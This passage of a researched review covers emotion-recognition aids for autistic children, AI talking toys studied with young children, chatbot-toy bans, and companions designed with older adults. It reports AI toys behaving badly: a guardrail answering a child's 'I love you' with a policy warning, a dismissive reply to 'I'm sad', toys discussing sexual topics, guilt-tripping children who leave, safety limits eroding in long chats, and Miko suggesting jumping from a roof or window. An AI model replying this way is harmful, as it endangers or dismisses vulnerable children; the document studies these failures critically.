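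Newer reviews have found few strong trials of similar tools. Hamid, Ul Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Digital Health Technologies in the Management of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, found 12 randomised trials of digital tools of all kinds, with 622 participants in total. Kuca, Stencel and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder*, reviewed 14 studies of AI tools, including robots and virtual reality. Many studies reported gains, but samples often had fewer than 20 people, none included adults, and there was very little evidence on whether skills lasted in everyday life. They count Superpower Glass among the tools that didn't improve emotion recognition. However, they present the 4.58-point difference between the groups in that trial as the treated children's own gain, so their summary of it should be read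 with care.

*Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults* (Reed, Bastiani and colleagues, 2025) is a much better test of emotion training, though it used no glasses or emotion recognition software. In the study, 184 adults who identified as autistic did four online sessions over about two weeks. The training group saw a computer-generated face showing one of six emotions at varying intensity, chose a word for the emotion and tried again until they were right. The sham group did the same with coloured rectangles.

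The training group's accuracy rose from 67% to 81%, and the sham group's from 67% to 69%. Two weeks later the training group was still ahead, by 79% to 71%, and it also did better on a face it hadn't practised with (78% to 72%). But the groups did not differ meaningfully on a ten-item social skills scale. The training group reported a greater increase in social interactions at the two-week follow-up, rating it 38 out of 100 against the sham group's 28. The training group may have expected this increase after four sessions studying faces, whereas the sham group, which had studied rectangles, had no reason to.

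The Stanford trial found better social scores without clearly better recognition, and Reed and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies had very different participants and training, but neither supports the assumption that learning to label expressions makes social life easier.

### The double empathy problem

The glasses are also designed on the assumption that the child is the one who needs to change. *Superpower Glass* describes children with developmental disorders as "almost unanimously" struggling with social interactions. If Jimmy and his mother misunderstand each other, the system trains Jimmy to read her face but doesn't help her understand why the order of the cutlery matters to him.

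Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, gave this objection its best-known form in 2012. Milton argued that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people goes both ways, and called this the double empathy problem. Non-autistic people often misread autistic people, whose expressions and ways of showing interest may differ from their own. Because non-autistic people are the majority, people treat their misreadings as normal and those of autistic people as a symptom. A test that measures only whether autistic people can read other people's faces can find a deficit only in autistic people.

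The scores are open to a related criticism, because improving on the SRS-2 means scoring as less autistic. Two of the items that changed most in the home study were "Does not join group activities unless told to do so" and becoming upset "in a situation with lots of things going on". A child who prefers to play alone or dislikes noise gets a worse score. A better score could mean that the child is happier in company, or has learned to put up with it. Parents also praised increased eye contact, which some autistic people find uncomfortable. The trial's outcomes did not include the children's own accounts of whether life had become easier. Reed and colleagues note criticism that social skills training can leave people feeling unable to be authentic.

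Still, some families and autistic people want this kind of help. In Science News' *Google Glass could help children with autism socialize with others*, a mother says the change she saw in her son's behaviour lasted after treatment, and recalls him telling her, "Mommy, I can read minds." Twelve of the 14 children in the home study said they would want to use the glasses outside the home. Reed and colleagues' participants rated emotion training at 69 out of 100 for usefulness to autistic people if they had received it, and 68 if they had only seen rectangles, which suggests that the idea itself appealed to them. These groups are selective, since ten of the families who enrolled in the home study never reached the final interview, and the adults had chosen to join a study. The double empathy problem doesn't rule out teaching people to read expressions, but it implies that such training addresses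 at most half of the problem and that the learner should be able to refuse it. Refusing is easier for an adult taking an online course than for a six-year-old whose parents and therapist have agreed to a programme.

### Who sets the goal

The Stanford team also describes its early work as co-design, saying in the interview *Augmented Reality Glasses to Improve Socialization Skills in Children with ASD* that laboratory and home "codesign with families" came before the trial. *A Wearable Social Interaction Aid for Children with Autism* (Wall, 2020) reports that 28 families took part in the home design study. The children chose the name Superpower Glass, and the developers changed the prototype in response to families' comments.

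However, the developers had already settled the purpose of the glasses, so the children could help improve them but had no chance to ask for a different product. Daniels and colleagues list the questions they asked the children at the end, which covered whether the games were fun, whether the glasses got hot and whether the child preferred sounds or pictures. All 14 children wanted more games or more complex ones. They did not ask whether the children wanted to get better at reading faces, or what they wished their families understood about them.

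Reed and colleagues use co-design differently. Their training task belongs to a larger toolkit that autistic people and others helped to develop, and one of its aims is mutual understanding of differences in how people express and recognise emotion. They also want future studies to use social measures that autistic people consider useful. Their own trial met neither goal, since it measured only how well autistic participants read faces and took its social skills scale from a questionnaire about autistic traits. As they point out, it isn't surprising that scores on this scale didn't change. People can get on better with others without becoming less autistic.

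The choice of goal affects both the product and the test of whether it works:

| Goal | What a team might build | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| The child understands the family's expressions | Glasses that label relatives' faces | How many expressions the child names correctly |
| The family understands the child's signals | A tool that helps relatives learn what the child's sounds and movements mean | How often relatives' interpretations match the child's own account |
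| Both understand each other | A way to go over a disagreement together | Whether both feel understood, and whether the same disagreement keeps happening |

ECHOS, the phone platform on which caregivers label autistic people's states, is closer to the second goal than the glasses are. Superpower Glass already let parent and child watch video together, which could have served the third goal. Jimmy could have learned from the video why his mother shouted, and she could have learned why he was sorting the forks.

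## Talking toys tested with young children

Superpower Glass told children what other people seemed to feel. A newer kind of toy responds to what children say about their own feelings, and can do so without emotion recognition. It has a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection to a large language model. Software transcribes the child's speech, the model writes a reply, and the toy speaks it aloud. The toy's response to "I'm sad" therefore depends on whether the software transcribes the words correctly and on what the model writes.

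Companies sold an estimated 22 million toys with built-in AI in 2025, according to *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026). Research on them is scarce. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases for studies of generative AI toys designed for children aged five and under, and only seven of the 346 results qualified. All seven were published between 2019 and 2022, before large language models became common in toys, and they contained little or no evidence about children's development, mental health or privacy.

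### The Cambridge study of Gabbo

The University of Cambridge project AI in the Early Years, led by Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, tried to fill some of this gap. Its first report came out in March 2026. The researchers focused on children from highly disadvantaged areas. They first surveyed early-years practitioners, who work with children up to about five, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. Finally, at children's centres in London, they filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by the company Curio. After each session they interviewed the child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the child talk.

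According to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, nearly half of the surveyed practitioners didn't know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and 69% said their sector needed more guidance. The summary doesn't give the number of people surveyed, so it is hard to judge how reliable the percentages are.

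*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, the project's paper on the practitioners, describes three main concerns they raised in discussions. They feared effects that nobody yet understands, especially on privacy and on keeping children safe. They could imagine a toy helping with language and communication, but thought it shouldn't act as a friend. They also worried that any benefits would go only to families who could afford the toys.

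Most of the parents also hoped the toy would improve their child's communication skills, and one told the researchers, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." The hope is reasonable, because young children learn language partly through conversation, but one play session can't show whether a child's language improves. A proper test would have to compare the toy with something else a family could do in the same half hour, such as reading a picture book together, because a toy might help more than silence but less than a parent.

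### "I love you" and "I'm sad"

Two exchanges from the play sessions have attracted most of the attention. A five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", and it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." A three-year-old said "I'm sad", and Gabbo answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going."

Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* describes an exchange in which a toy misheard a child's "I'm sad" as "you're sad". Its answer would have made sense if the child had said that. The mistake changed whose feelings the conversation was about, but a developer who scores speech software by the share of words it gets right would count it as no worse than mishearing "dinosaur" as "dinosaurs". The researchers note that the reply may have suggested to the child that the sadness was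 unimportant.

In the "I love you" exchange, the toy seems to have recognized the child's words correctly. Gibson told Dezeen that the reply might be a case of "overcompensation" by a guardrail, a rule or filter that stops a model from discussing certain things. Better speech or emotion recognition wouldn't have helped, because someone had decided that the topic was risky. The toy then gave a warning in language a five-year-old wouldn't understand.

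It is harder to say how the toy should have answered the child's "I love you". Replying "I love you too" would please the child, but it is false, and Goodacre worries about toys that affirm their friendship with children who are only starting to learn what friendship means. Gibson suggested thanking the child, explaining that a toy doesn't have feelings as the child does, and offering a hug. Gibson added that researchers would have to test this reply with families too. A three-year-old might find it reassuring, confusing or boring.

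Goodacre mainly worries that a child may tell the toy about a feeling instead of telling an adult. If the toy then responds badly, the child gets no comfort from either. This seems the most important point in the study, but it concerns what might happen at home, and a parent was present in the sessions. Nobody yet knows how often children confide in a toy when they would otherwise have gone to a parent.

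### Taking turns and pretending

Gabbo also had trouble with ordinary conversation. *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* explains that it sometimes didn't respond to children who interrupted it, because its microphone wasn't active while it spoke. This disrupted a counting game, for example. Some children carried on, but several became visibly frustrated.

Gabbo also mistook parents' voices for the child's, which made it difficult for a family to play with it together. Goodacre and Gibson regard both social play, which involves several people, and pretend play as important parts of early development. Gabbo was bad at pretend play too. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When another child told it to go to sleep, it explained that it didn't sleep.

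The children nonetheless hugged and kissed the toy, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the project's paper on the play sessions, also reports that children were curious about what the toy could perceive and wanted to include other people in the game.

Many of the adults feared that children would form parasocial relationships, or one-sided bonds, with such toys. The hugs are weak evidence of this, because children also hug soft toys that can't talk. Goodacre accepts that the affection may simply reflect a vivid imagination. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to watch the same children with the same toy switched off.

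Fixing Gabbo's faults might increase the risk that children become attached to it. R.J. Cross of the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, distinguishes problems that arise when the technology doesn't work from those that arise when it works too well, such as a toy that convincingly promises to be a child's best friend. More accurate emotion recognition could make things worse for employees who want to hide their feelings, and a toy that always says the right thing could similarly be harder for a child to stop playing with.

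### Recommendations and the maker's position

The Cambridge report recommends that toy makers test their products with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release. It also recommends that regulators require safety marks and clearer privacy policies, and limit how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. The Childhood Trust, the charity that produced the report with the university, adds in *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* that model providers should give access only to companies that show they follow ethical design principles. Parents are advised to keep the toys in shared rooms, play alongside their children and talk about what the toy says.

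The report treats psychological safety as a design requirement, much like the absence of small parts a child could swallow. This covers how a toy responds to feelings, whether it suits the child's stage of development, and whether it uses tricks to keep the child playing. Goodacre would also like packaging to carry a label, similar to a nutrition label, stating which language model the toy uses, what data it was trained on and which guardrails it has.

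A label naming the toy's model would help a specialist, but most parents couldn't tell from the name how the toy will respond to a crying child. A test result would be more useful, such as how often the toy sent an upset child to an adult. There is no agreed test for this yet.

In *The Truth About AI Toys and Emotional Attachment*, an article for parents, Curio accepts that children become attached faster and more deeply to a toy that answers back than to an ordinary soft toy, but says this isn't automatically a problem. It says its toys listen only when someone switches them on. Curio deletes voice recordings once it has transcribed them, and keeps the transcripts for 90 days unless a parent asks for earlier deletion. It also says that toy makers, itself included, must actively avoid designs that make a child feel bad for leaving.

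The article doesn't mention the Cambridge study. It discusses the University of Washington's work with Curio toys and says children were delighted when the toys told them their favourite colours and birthdays. It attributes the slow and inaccurate responses to early hardware that needs "some polishing", which is a more favourable account than what the Washington researchers saw.

### Four roles for children in design

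Children can take part in research on a product in very different ways. Allison Druin, a computer scientist who spent years designing technology with children, distinguished four roles:

| Role | What children do | When they join |
|---|---|---|
| User | Use a finished product while adults study what happens | After release |
| Tester | Try out prototypes, so that the maker can fix faults | Before release |
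| Informant | Give advice when the designers think it would help | At stages the designers choose |
| Design partner | Work with adults as equals on what to build and how | Throughout |

The roles build on each other, so a design partner may also test and use the product. Partner isn't always the best role for a child, because a three-year-old would find it hard to sit through months of design meetings, and watching that child play may reveal more. But only a partner has a say in whether the product should exist or what it is for.

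The children in the Cambridge study took part as users of Gabbo, a toy already on sale, and showed what went wrong with it. Interviews and drawings also let them give some opinions, but these could influence only later toys or rules.

### The Washington sessions

KidsTeam UW is a design group at the University of Washington in which children and researchers meet regularly to work on technology. It follows Cooperative Inquiry, a method that grew out of Druin's work and treats children as experts in being children. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions in October 2025 with eight members aged 6 to 11. Three of them used AI daily, and one said they never used it.

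Each session lasted about 90 minutes and began with snacks and a warm-up discussion. Small groups then spent 45 minutes playing freely with one of three Curio toys (Gabbo, Grem or Grok) and drawing comics. At the end, everyone shared their ideas. If play stalled, the adults could offer a few prepared suggestions, such as asking the toy for a story.

The comics came from an exercise called "What happens next?" Researchers prepared seven short scenes that each broke off at an awkward moment. In one, a toy repeated a child's secret in front of the family. In another, it forgot the child's friends and asked for money to remember them. Each child finished at least three scenes by drawing, writing or talking.

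The researchers collected the comics, the conversation logs from Curio's app and 262 minutes of video. Two of them summarised the videos in five-minute segments and labelled passages in the summaries with codes such as "Conversation Breakdown" and "Conversation Repair". The team settled disagreements by discussion, so the study has no agreement score like the one for the office diaries.

At first the children treated the toys like new acquaintances. They asked for names, birthdays and favourite things, and squealed when a toy said its favourite number was seven. One girl asked if a toy had a phone number. A boy, Elias (all names are pseudonyms), tickled a toy's toes and was disappointed that it didn't react.

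Then the conversations started to break down. The toys recognised "go to sleep" as the command to stop, but not "go to bed". Elias tried several versions and complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When a girl asked for a story and then asked the toy to continue, it stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. Two boys said the toy was "advertising" when it told them to use Curio's app.

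The children didn't give up straight away. They repeated themselves, spoke louder, shook the toys and hit them on the head. Elias and another boy told one toy, "Stop. You're arrested." Some children also tried to find the toys' limits, and one child cheered when a toy couldn't answer a deliberately confusing sum. Another found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12".

Some of the play became hostile. Children called the toys ugly, dumb and evil, and joked about throwing one in the ocean. The toys stayed cheerful. When the children laughed at one toy, it mistook their mockery for enjoyment and said it was glad to have made them smile. When a boy spoke of "killing Grok", a toy misheard this as "killing rocks" and replied with unrelated information.

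### What the children wanted

Much of what the children asked for was physical or social. They wanted a toy that laughs when tickled, can draw, and can hold a conversation with another toy. One boy put two of the toys side by side to see if they would talk, but they couldn't keep a conversation going. The children also wanted the toys to listen. Two boys said Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, interrupts less and responds faster than their toys.

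In the comics, children dealt with the toys' failures in different ways. One girl kept asking until the toy told the right version of a story, and another haggled over the $4.99 monthly fee for its memory. When the toy revealed a secret, Elias threw it in the trash, while a girl called Ivy thought it should apologise and decided not to tell it any more secrets. These scenes can't show how worried the children were about secrets or fees, because adults wrote all seven, each about something going wrong. Curio says it charges no subscription, so the fee was a guess about the future.

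In one scene, which is close to the Cambridge researchers' concern, a toy calls an upset child a "cry baby". A girl called Sofia drew the child confronting the toy and, when that fails, going to her sister for help. It is encouraging that the child turns to a person, but Sofia was calmly solving somebody else's problem, and a younger child in tears may act quite differently.

Dangol and colleagues recommend that toys stop when a child wants to stop, cope with interruptions, and follow the child's imagination instead of steering play back to set activities. What happened in the tests supports these suggestions well. They also ask how a toy might set boundaries, resist or signal discomfort when a child is cruel to it, so that children don't learn that cruelty has no consequences.

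This last idea conflicts with the Cambridge advice. A toy that signals discomfort gives a child the impression that it has feelings, and a toy that seems hurt may be harder to leave. The problem also may not need solving. As Dangol and colleagues note, breaking toys and pretend aggression are a normal part of childhood, and people don't expect a doll to object. If a toy must respond, it could decline to play a game about hurting people without claiming that the game hurts it.

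Of Druin's four roles, these children came closest to being design partners, but they were partners of the researchers, not of Curio. The toys were already on sale, so the children had no direct way to change them. They were in a similar position to the autistic children who tried Superpower Glass at home, except that the Washington children were free to say they would throw the product away.

### What such sessions can and can't show

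Asking young children how they feel is difficult. A three-year-old can't fill in a mood questionnaire, may not have a word for the feeling, and may say yes to please the adult. The Cambridge researchers therefore combined video, drawing, and interviews with parent and child. Each source has faults. Parents may see what they hope or fear, and a hug on video could be love or a game. But if a child looks frustrated and says the toy wouldn't listen, and the parent also noticed the frustration, the researchers can be fairly confident that the child was frustrated.

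Adults also influenced the sessions. Parents sat in on the Cambridge sessions, and their voices sometimes confused the toy. In Washington, adults taught the children the stop command and suggested things to say. They had also trained to notice when one person was dominating a group. The children already knew these adults, which probably made it easier to complain about the toys.

Parents have to give permission for a child to take part in research, but researchers should also ask for the child's own agreement, called assent. Dangol and colleagues obtained both, used materials suited to the children's ages, and told the Washington children that they could leave at any time, though the children struggled to make the toy be quiet. An explanation of data storage means little to a three-year-old, so assent at that age mostly consists of noticing when the child has had enough and stopping. Children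 have no such protection when they use a toy at home. Once a parent switches it on, the child and any friend who comes to play become data subjects whose conversations are stored as text.

Both samples were small, so, like the study of 15 office workers, they can show that failures happen but not how often. They also can't rule out a reaction that the researchers didn't see. If each child has a probability *p* of showing a bad reaction, the chance that none of *n* children shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A study of 14 children would therefore miss a reaction that affects one child in 20 about 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). It would miss a reaction that affects about one child in five about 5% of the time.

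Neither study followed the children beyond a first encounter or two. After a month, the children might have found the toys less exciting, or become less frustrated as they learned the right commands. Attachment, if it develops, would take longer to appear. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes two children, aged five and six, who named an AI toy Gremmy, put it to bed among their stuffed animals and kept returning to it. Days later, one mentioned something it had taught her. When the battery ran out, the toy told the children to find a charger without suggesting that they ask an adult, and the five-year-old searched the house. This is only one family, but a single supervised session would probably not have revealed these behaviours.

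The Cambridge team ran its sessions in spring 2025, and a software update could have changed Gabbo's replies since then. Safety results for any toy that depends on a remote language model should include the test date and product version.

### Testing a toy with an upset child

Adults have done most of the safety testing. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews media for families, had its researchers try several AI toys and judged the risks for young children "unacceptable". PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in 2026. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some discussed sexually explicit topics or acted upset when a child had to leave, and that their safety limits weakened as conversations went on. According to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), when a tester told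 the robot Miko about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from, it replied, "You could try a tree, a bench, your roof, or a window."

Tests in which someone pretends to be a young child are good at finding dangerous replies from the toy, but they can't show what a child does after hearing one. The tester also doesn't sound like a crying four-year-old.

A better test would begin without children present. Researchers would collect recordings of young children saying things like "I'm sad", "my tummy hurts" or "nobody likes me", including some in tears or with a television on in the background. They would play each recording to the toy many times, both at the start of a conversation and an hour into it, because a language model can answer differently each time. Specialists in child development, who didn't know which toy they were judging, would then rate every reply. A good reply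 would acknowledge the feeling, make no false claim about the toy's own feelings, and suggest finding a grown-up.

If 300 such trials produced no harmful reply, the true rate would probably be below 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a rate close to 1%, a child who says something sad to the toy every day could get three or four harmful replies a year. Replies that put a child in physical danger need a much lower limit, which requires many more trials.

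Only a toy that passed should be tested with children. It would be wrong to make a child miserable for the test, but researchers could study the small upsets that happen in any playroom, such as a tower of bricks collapsing. They could give some children the talking toy, some the same toy switched off, and some a version that answers any sign of distress with one fixed sentence about telling a grown-up. A parent would be nearby, and the session would stop if the child didn't settle. The main outcome would be whether the child went to an adult, and how soon. How quickly the child calmed down would matter too, but a toy could calm a child by distracting them from something a parent ought to know about.

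The last stage would be a randomised home trial lasting several months, comparing the talking toy with an ordinary soft toy. Parents would keep a short diary of when their child was upset and how they found out. The toy would count as safe if children went on bringing their troubles to people about as often as before. The trial wouldn't settle every question, such as whether the company should alert parents whenever a child sounds distressed. Alerts would usually help, but a child who is afraid of a parent would be worse off if that parent got one.

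### Bans and proposals by December 2026

California legislators acted without waiting for such trials, and Senate Bill 867 became law on 10 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) summarises it as a ban on making or selling any toy that contains a companion chatbot, meaning one that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The ban lasts until 1 January 2031. Senator Steve Padilla's office, in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, describes it as a four-year pause covering toys for children under 16. In December, Belsky (2026) wrote in *When a toy becomes a friend* that sales would pause, so the ban had not yet taken effect.

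On 24 November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. It starts on 22 February 2027, too late for the Christmas season, and the state can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. GeekRadar's *New York's chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) explains that the law applies to an "AI companion", defined as a system that remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

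This definition addresses attachment more than bad responses to emotion. A toy that has no memory and never asks about feelings would seem to fall outside the New York law, yet it could still respond dismissively to a child who says "I'm sad". A maker could therefore comply by removing the features that help a toy build a relationship, and leave the child no better protected from dismissive responses.

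The industry's Toy Association wants the products studied and opposes moratoriums. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that a ban removes any incentive to compete on safety because it outlaws the safest toys along with the worst. This is a fair criticism of a permanent ban. A temporary ban can still reward safety if legislators set a standard that toys must meet to be allowed back, but so far neither state has done so. Supporters of the bans can point out that makers were already free to compete on safety, and testers still found toys that talked about sex and matches.

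New York planned to use the time for research. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) required state agencies to report within four years on matters including emotional attachment, the replacement of human contact, and how the toys respond to a child in danger of physical or emotional harm. But that version also banned distributing the toys, with no exemption for research. If the final law has no exemption either, a home trial like the one described above might have to take place in another state.

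In October 2026 New York also banned companies from offering children chatbot features that foster emotional dependency. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* reports that US senators have proposed the GUARD Act, which would stop companies from providing AI companions to minors. It also reports that the European Union's AI Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children. A Maryland bill to regulate AI toys failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. New York's ban on AI toys will end in early 2032 unless legislators extend it or replace it with conditions on sales.

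## Emotion-aware companions designed with older adults

Older adults, like young children, often get technology that other people designed for them. Companies and universities have built voice assistants, on-screen coaches and robots to keep older people company or support their health. Many developers want these companions to notice how the user feels, but emotion recognition works poorly for older people, partly because developers have little data from them. When designers asked older people what they wanted from a companion, the answers were mostly about listening, memory and control.

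### Why standard systems fit older people badly

The European EMPATHIC project set out to build a virtual coach, an on-screen character to help healthy older people stay well and independent. *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach* (Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project recorded 157 people in Spain, France and Norway, with an average age of about 72, talking to an early version of the coach. Each participant had two conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, the second about their eating habits. They believed the coach was automatic, but a person in another room controlled it.

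Some annotators listened to the recordings and rated the voices, using labels such as calm, pleased or puzzled. Others watched muted video and rated the faces, using labels such as neutral, happy or pensive. Both sets of labels record observed emotion, and they often didn't match. When someone's face looked happy, their voice sounded pleased only about 30% of the time.

Palmero and colleagues then trained models on three kinds of signal: the voice, the face, and gaze combined with head movement. They scored each model by its average recall across three labels, so random guessing would score about 33%.

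| Labels the model had to match | Best single signal | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners' labels | Voice, 67% | Voice and face, 68% |
| Viewers' labels, person speaking | Face, 68% | Face, voice and gaze, 73% |
| Viewers' labels, person silent | Face, 68% | Face and gaze, 75% |

These models are several years old, but newer ones would have the same difficulty with ordinary conversation because people are calm most of the time. Of the speech that listeners labelled calm, pleased or puzzled, about 96% was calm. The voice model recognised 76% of the calm speech, so it must have labelled the rest, roughly 17,000 short segments, pleased or puzzled. It correctly identified only about 2,000 segments of pleasure or puzzlement, so it was right about one time in ten when it reported either emotion.

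The researchers excluded sadness because it appeared in only 152 of nearly 76,000 segments, so the finished models could not detect it. Its rarity is unsurprising, since the volunteers were chatting politely about food, but it means that a companion trained on such conversations isn't ready for someone who has just lost a husband or wife.

Palmero and colleagues give several reasons why older people's emotions are harder to classify. They knew of only two datasets devoted to older adults in which nobody was acting. Ageing changes faces and voices, and older people tend to show less intense expressions, which are harder for software to recognise. Models trained on other age groups do worse on older people, and models trained on older people also tend to score lower. The gaze software, too, was trained on datasets with no older adults in them.

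Culture matters too, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Adding recordings from the other two countries made the voice model more accurate for Spanish and Norwegian speakers, but up to 4% less accurate for French speakers. French people may express pleasure differently, but the French annotators also agreed with each other least, so the problem may lie in their labels.

Newer off-the-shelf software had similar trouble. López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*, tested it on the 78 Spanish participants from the virtual coach recordings and on 16 older people talking to a human interviewer. In the coach recordings, the face software mostly agreed with annotators about happiness, but it often labelled faces sad that annotators saw as neutral or pensive. A program trained on Spanish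 social media posts classified people's words as positive, neutral or negative. Its agreement with annotators ranged from 25% to 80%, depending on the person.

Smiles were a poor guide to whether people's words were positive. Annotators rated the words as positive 34% of the time when a smile detector found a smile and 33% of the time when it didn't. The detector makes mistakes, and people also smile out of courtesy, even at a virtual coach.

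Neither study included younger people, so neither shows how many of the software's mistakes are due to age. Software also misread office workers in similar ways, though they were of working age. Individual differences may matter at least as much as age. If agreement runs from 25% to 80% among people of one country and age group, a model built for "older Spanish speakers" would still work poorly for some of them. Adjusting the software to each person might help, as it did for the relatives of children who wore Superpower Glass, but the adjusted software would still report what an observer sees.

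### MeBo: eleven people and a Memory Box

MeBo is a voice-based companion that talks with older people about their memories. Like the talking toys, it runs on a language model and doesn't classify emotions from faces. It began as an idea called Memory Box, a program that would prompt people for memories and store them (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026, *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*).

Eleven Americans aged 63 to 78 helped develop the idea, each in a 90-minute video call. They warmed up by recalling a memory, then looked at four storyboards, which are sequences of drawings showing how somebody might use a product. The storyboards showed a first conversation, a returning user with photographs, music bringing back memories, and an older person making plans that involved younger relatives.

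Participants then used cards on an online whiteboard to sort memory themes and triggers, such as childhood or songs, and to pick adjectives, roles and limits for the system's persona (the character it presents). Finally, they completed sentences such as "I wish the Memory Box could ..." and ranked the results.

Nearly all participants wanted the companion to be a warm, attentive listener, and they preferred it to be like a friend or sibling rather than a clinician. Most wanted it to listen more than it spoke, and one said that it should "know to shut up" while the characters in the music storyboard danced. Participants didn't want it to judge them, press them with questions, or claim that it shared a feeling or knew what a memory meant. They objected to a device that was always listening, and one participant wanted the device never to start a conversation.

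The designers turned many of these wishes into features:

| What participants wanted | What the designers built |
|---|---|
| A good listener | MeBo reacts briefly and asks one question at a time |
| A familiar character | Users choose a Witty Guide, Best Friend, Calm Companion or Historian, and a voice |
| Photographs and music that lead to stories | MeBo asks about the people and places connected with a picture or song |
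| A part for the family | Users can let relatives see or add to their memories, and can withdraw that access |
| No constant listening | MeBo's software listens for its name on the user's own computer before it sends any sound elsewhere |
| Control over what it remembers | A dashboard separates "You said this" from "MeBo noticed", and users can correct or delete entries |

The last feature is particularly useful for a system that deals with feelings. If MeBo infers that a user is worried about a sore knee, the user can see that this is an inference and remove it. Most emotion recognition products don't give people this chance to object.

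Rahman and colleagues credit the participants with turning a storage box into a companion, but the study materials had already suggested one. The storyboards included a system that remembered a returning user, and the persona cards asked people to choose a relationship. In *Older Adults Imagining Future Technologies in Participatory Design Workshops*, Zhao, Kelly and colleagues (2024) first asked 16 Australians aged 67 to 84 to write down activities that gave their lives meaning, and told them not to think about technology yet. By the final workshop, the participants' ideas had moved toward staying safe at home, which suggests that people who start from their own lives may not ask for a companion at all.

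The MeBo participants also didn't get everything they asked for. One would share personal memories only with a system that wasn't connected to an online AI, because those collect data. The version the researchers tested used Google's Gemini model for conversation, other companies' services for speech, and a cloud backup. Running everything on a home computer would probably have made MeBo slower and less fluent, so this may have been a reasonable choice. But while participants influenced what users could see and delete, the researchers decided where the data went.

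### A simulated year in one session

Rahman and colleagues next tried MeBo with 20 other people, aged 66 to 78. A companion's memory matters only if people use it repeatedly, so the researchers simulated a year of use in a 90-minute video session. Participants worked through eight scenario cards in the role of Alex Mitchell, a fictional 65-year-old, while also drawing on their own memories. The researchers had added invented history to Alex's account, such as a wedding song, for MeBo to recall.

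| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (10 to 50) | 39.80 | 42.50 |
| Negative feelings (10 to 50) | 11.85 | 10.55 |
| Feeling socially connected (1 to 7) | 6.20 | 6.45 |
| Loneliness (3 to 9) | 4.35 | 4.20 |

The first three changes were statistically significant, but the change in loneliness was not. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement in mood might have come from an hour of talking about happy times, or from a friendly researcher's attention. One participant who valued MeBo said that the emotion came from the memories, but that he wouldn't have reached them without MeBo.

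Participants also began the session feeling well connected and not very lonely, so there was little room for improvement. The study can't show how MeBo would affect an isolated person or, because it covered only one session, whether months of use would make anyone more or less lonely.

People found MeBo very easy to use, with an average score of 87.75 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, but they were less sure that they would use it. Seven of the 20 gave the highest possible rating for their intention to use it, and seven gave a rating at or below the middle of the scale. Some worried about advertisers exploiting what they had confessed, or about what relatives might see. One woman said there were parts of her life her daughters didn't know about.

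### Doctor, friend or child

An earlier study suggests that the right persona depends on the assistant's task. In *Beyond Functionality* (Hu, Desai and colleagues, 2024), 20 people aged 63 to 81 designed a voice assistant for health in a laboratory in the American Midwest. They first spent 10 to 15 minutes with a prototype on a smart speaker. Half heard a health story with questions along the way, and half followed a home exercise. They then spent 30 minutes writing, drawing or dictating conversations for the assistant they would like. Sixteen dictated at least some of their work to the researcher, which helped people who weren't sure where to begin.

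Eight participants wanted a professional, such as a doctor, nurse or exercise teacher, because they would trust the information more, while others preferred a friend. The researchers combined these ideas into four personas: an experienced doctor, a supportive nurse, a health buddy and a listening aunt. MeBo's participants had preferred familiar roles to clinical ones. The two results are compatible, since people want medical facts from somebody qualified but don't need a qualified listener for memories such as a childhood garden.

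The task also affected who people wanted to speak first. Most people who had tried the exercise prototype wanted the assistant to start the conversation, for example by reminding them to exercise. With MeBo, people were talking about their private lives and wanted to choose when to start. A single "older adult" setting would therefore not suit both uses. Some of Hu and colleagues' participants also asked for British, Irish or Australian accents, in some cases just because they found them charming. Designers who consider only failing eyesight and hearing would miss such preferences.

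*Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a robot's persona doesn't fit. In the study, 35 German-speaking people with an average age of 78 each talked to an unfamiliar human and a robot, in random order. The robot, Navel, is 72 centimetres tall and has large animated eyes. Participants knew it as Emma. An experimenter in another room chose its replies from a script.

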